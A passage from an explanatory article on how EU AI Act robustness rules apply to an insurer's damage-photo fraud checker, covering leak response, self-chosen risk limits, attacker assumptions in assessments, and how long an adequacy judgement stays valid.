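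Fraudsters may also respond to the lower payment limit by submitting more claims. If 20% of attempts succeed, the insurer would exceed its limit at about 313 attempts a year. It can't count the attempts that go unnoticed, but it could estimate their number by randomly checking paid claims.

The sums in the table measure the insurer's losses. Under the GDPR, the insurer must separately assess the harm a leak could do to its customers, even if it would cost the company little. For example, a thief could use the photos to find out where an expensive car is parked at night.

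If the parameters or code leak, the insurer suspends automatic payments and revokes the stolen access. It then removes the exempted garages from the code, retrains the model and tests the new version on adversarial examples from the leaked one. Automatic payments resume only when the expected damage is back below the limit. If the leak includes personal data, the insurer normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

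### Where "adequate" remains undefined

Another insurer with the same checker could accept losses of €600,000 a year, keep the old payment rules and still follow most of these texts. ETSI refers to the operator's own risk tolerance. The Fraunhofer catalogue requires a justified limit but does not set one. A draft European standard on AI risk management, described in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. Letting a company choose its own limit makes sense for purely financial losses, because the company bears them itself. It is harder to defend when a wrong decision injures someone or denies them a loan.

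The draft standard prEN 18282 may narrow what counts as adequate protection. Its scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But its clause on acceptance criteria for tests shares a single page with several other clauses, so it is unlikely to contain separate thresholds for cars, credit scoring and medical images. Providers may also use alternative measures if the usual ones are not reasonably attainable, but they must justify the choice in their documentation.

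The assumed attacker can matter as much as the threshold. If an assessor accepts encryption as protection against white-box attacks and tests only attacks by an outsider using public models, the photo checker may pass with an attack success rate of 20%. The same checker would fail a test with a 20% limit if the attacker had the parameters. Article 15 does not specify which attacker to assume. A useful assessment would report both results and the evidence that the secrets are likely to stay secret.

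The texts also do not specify how long a judgement that protection is adequate remains valid. Poretschkin and colleagues require operators to monitor research on new attacks and to review their protection at intervals the operators choose themselves. AI agents have recently made it much easier to analyse compiled programs and repair failed attacks, so an assessment from early 2025 may already underestimate what an attacker with little expertise can do.
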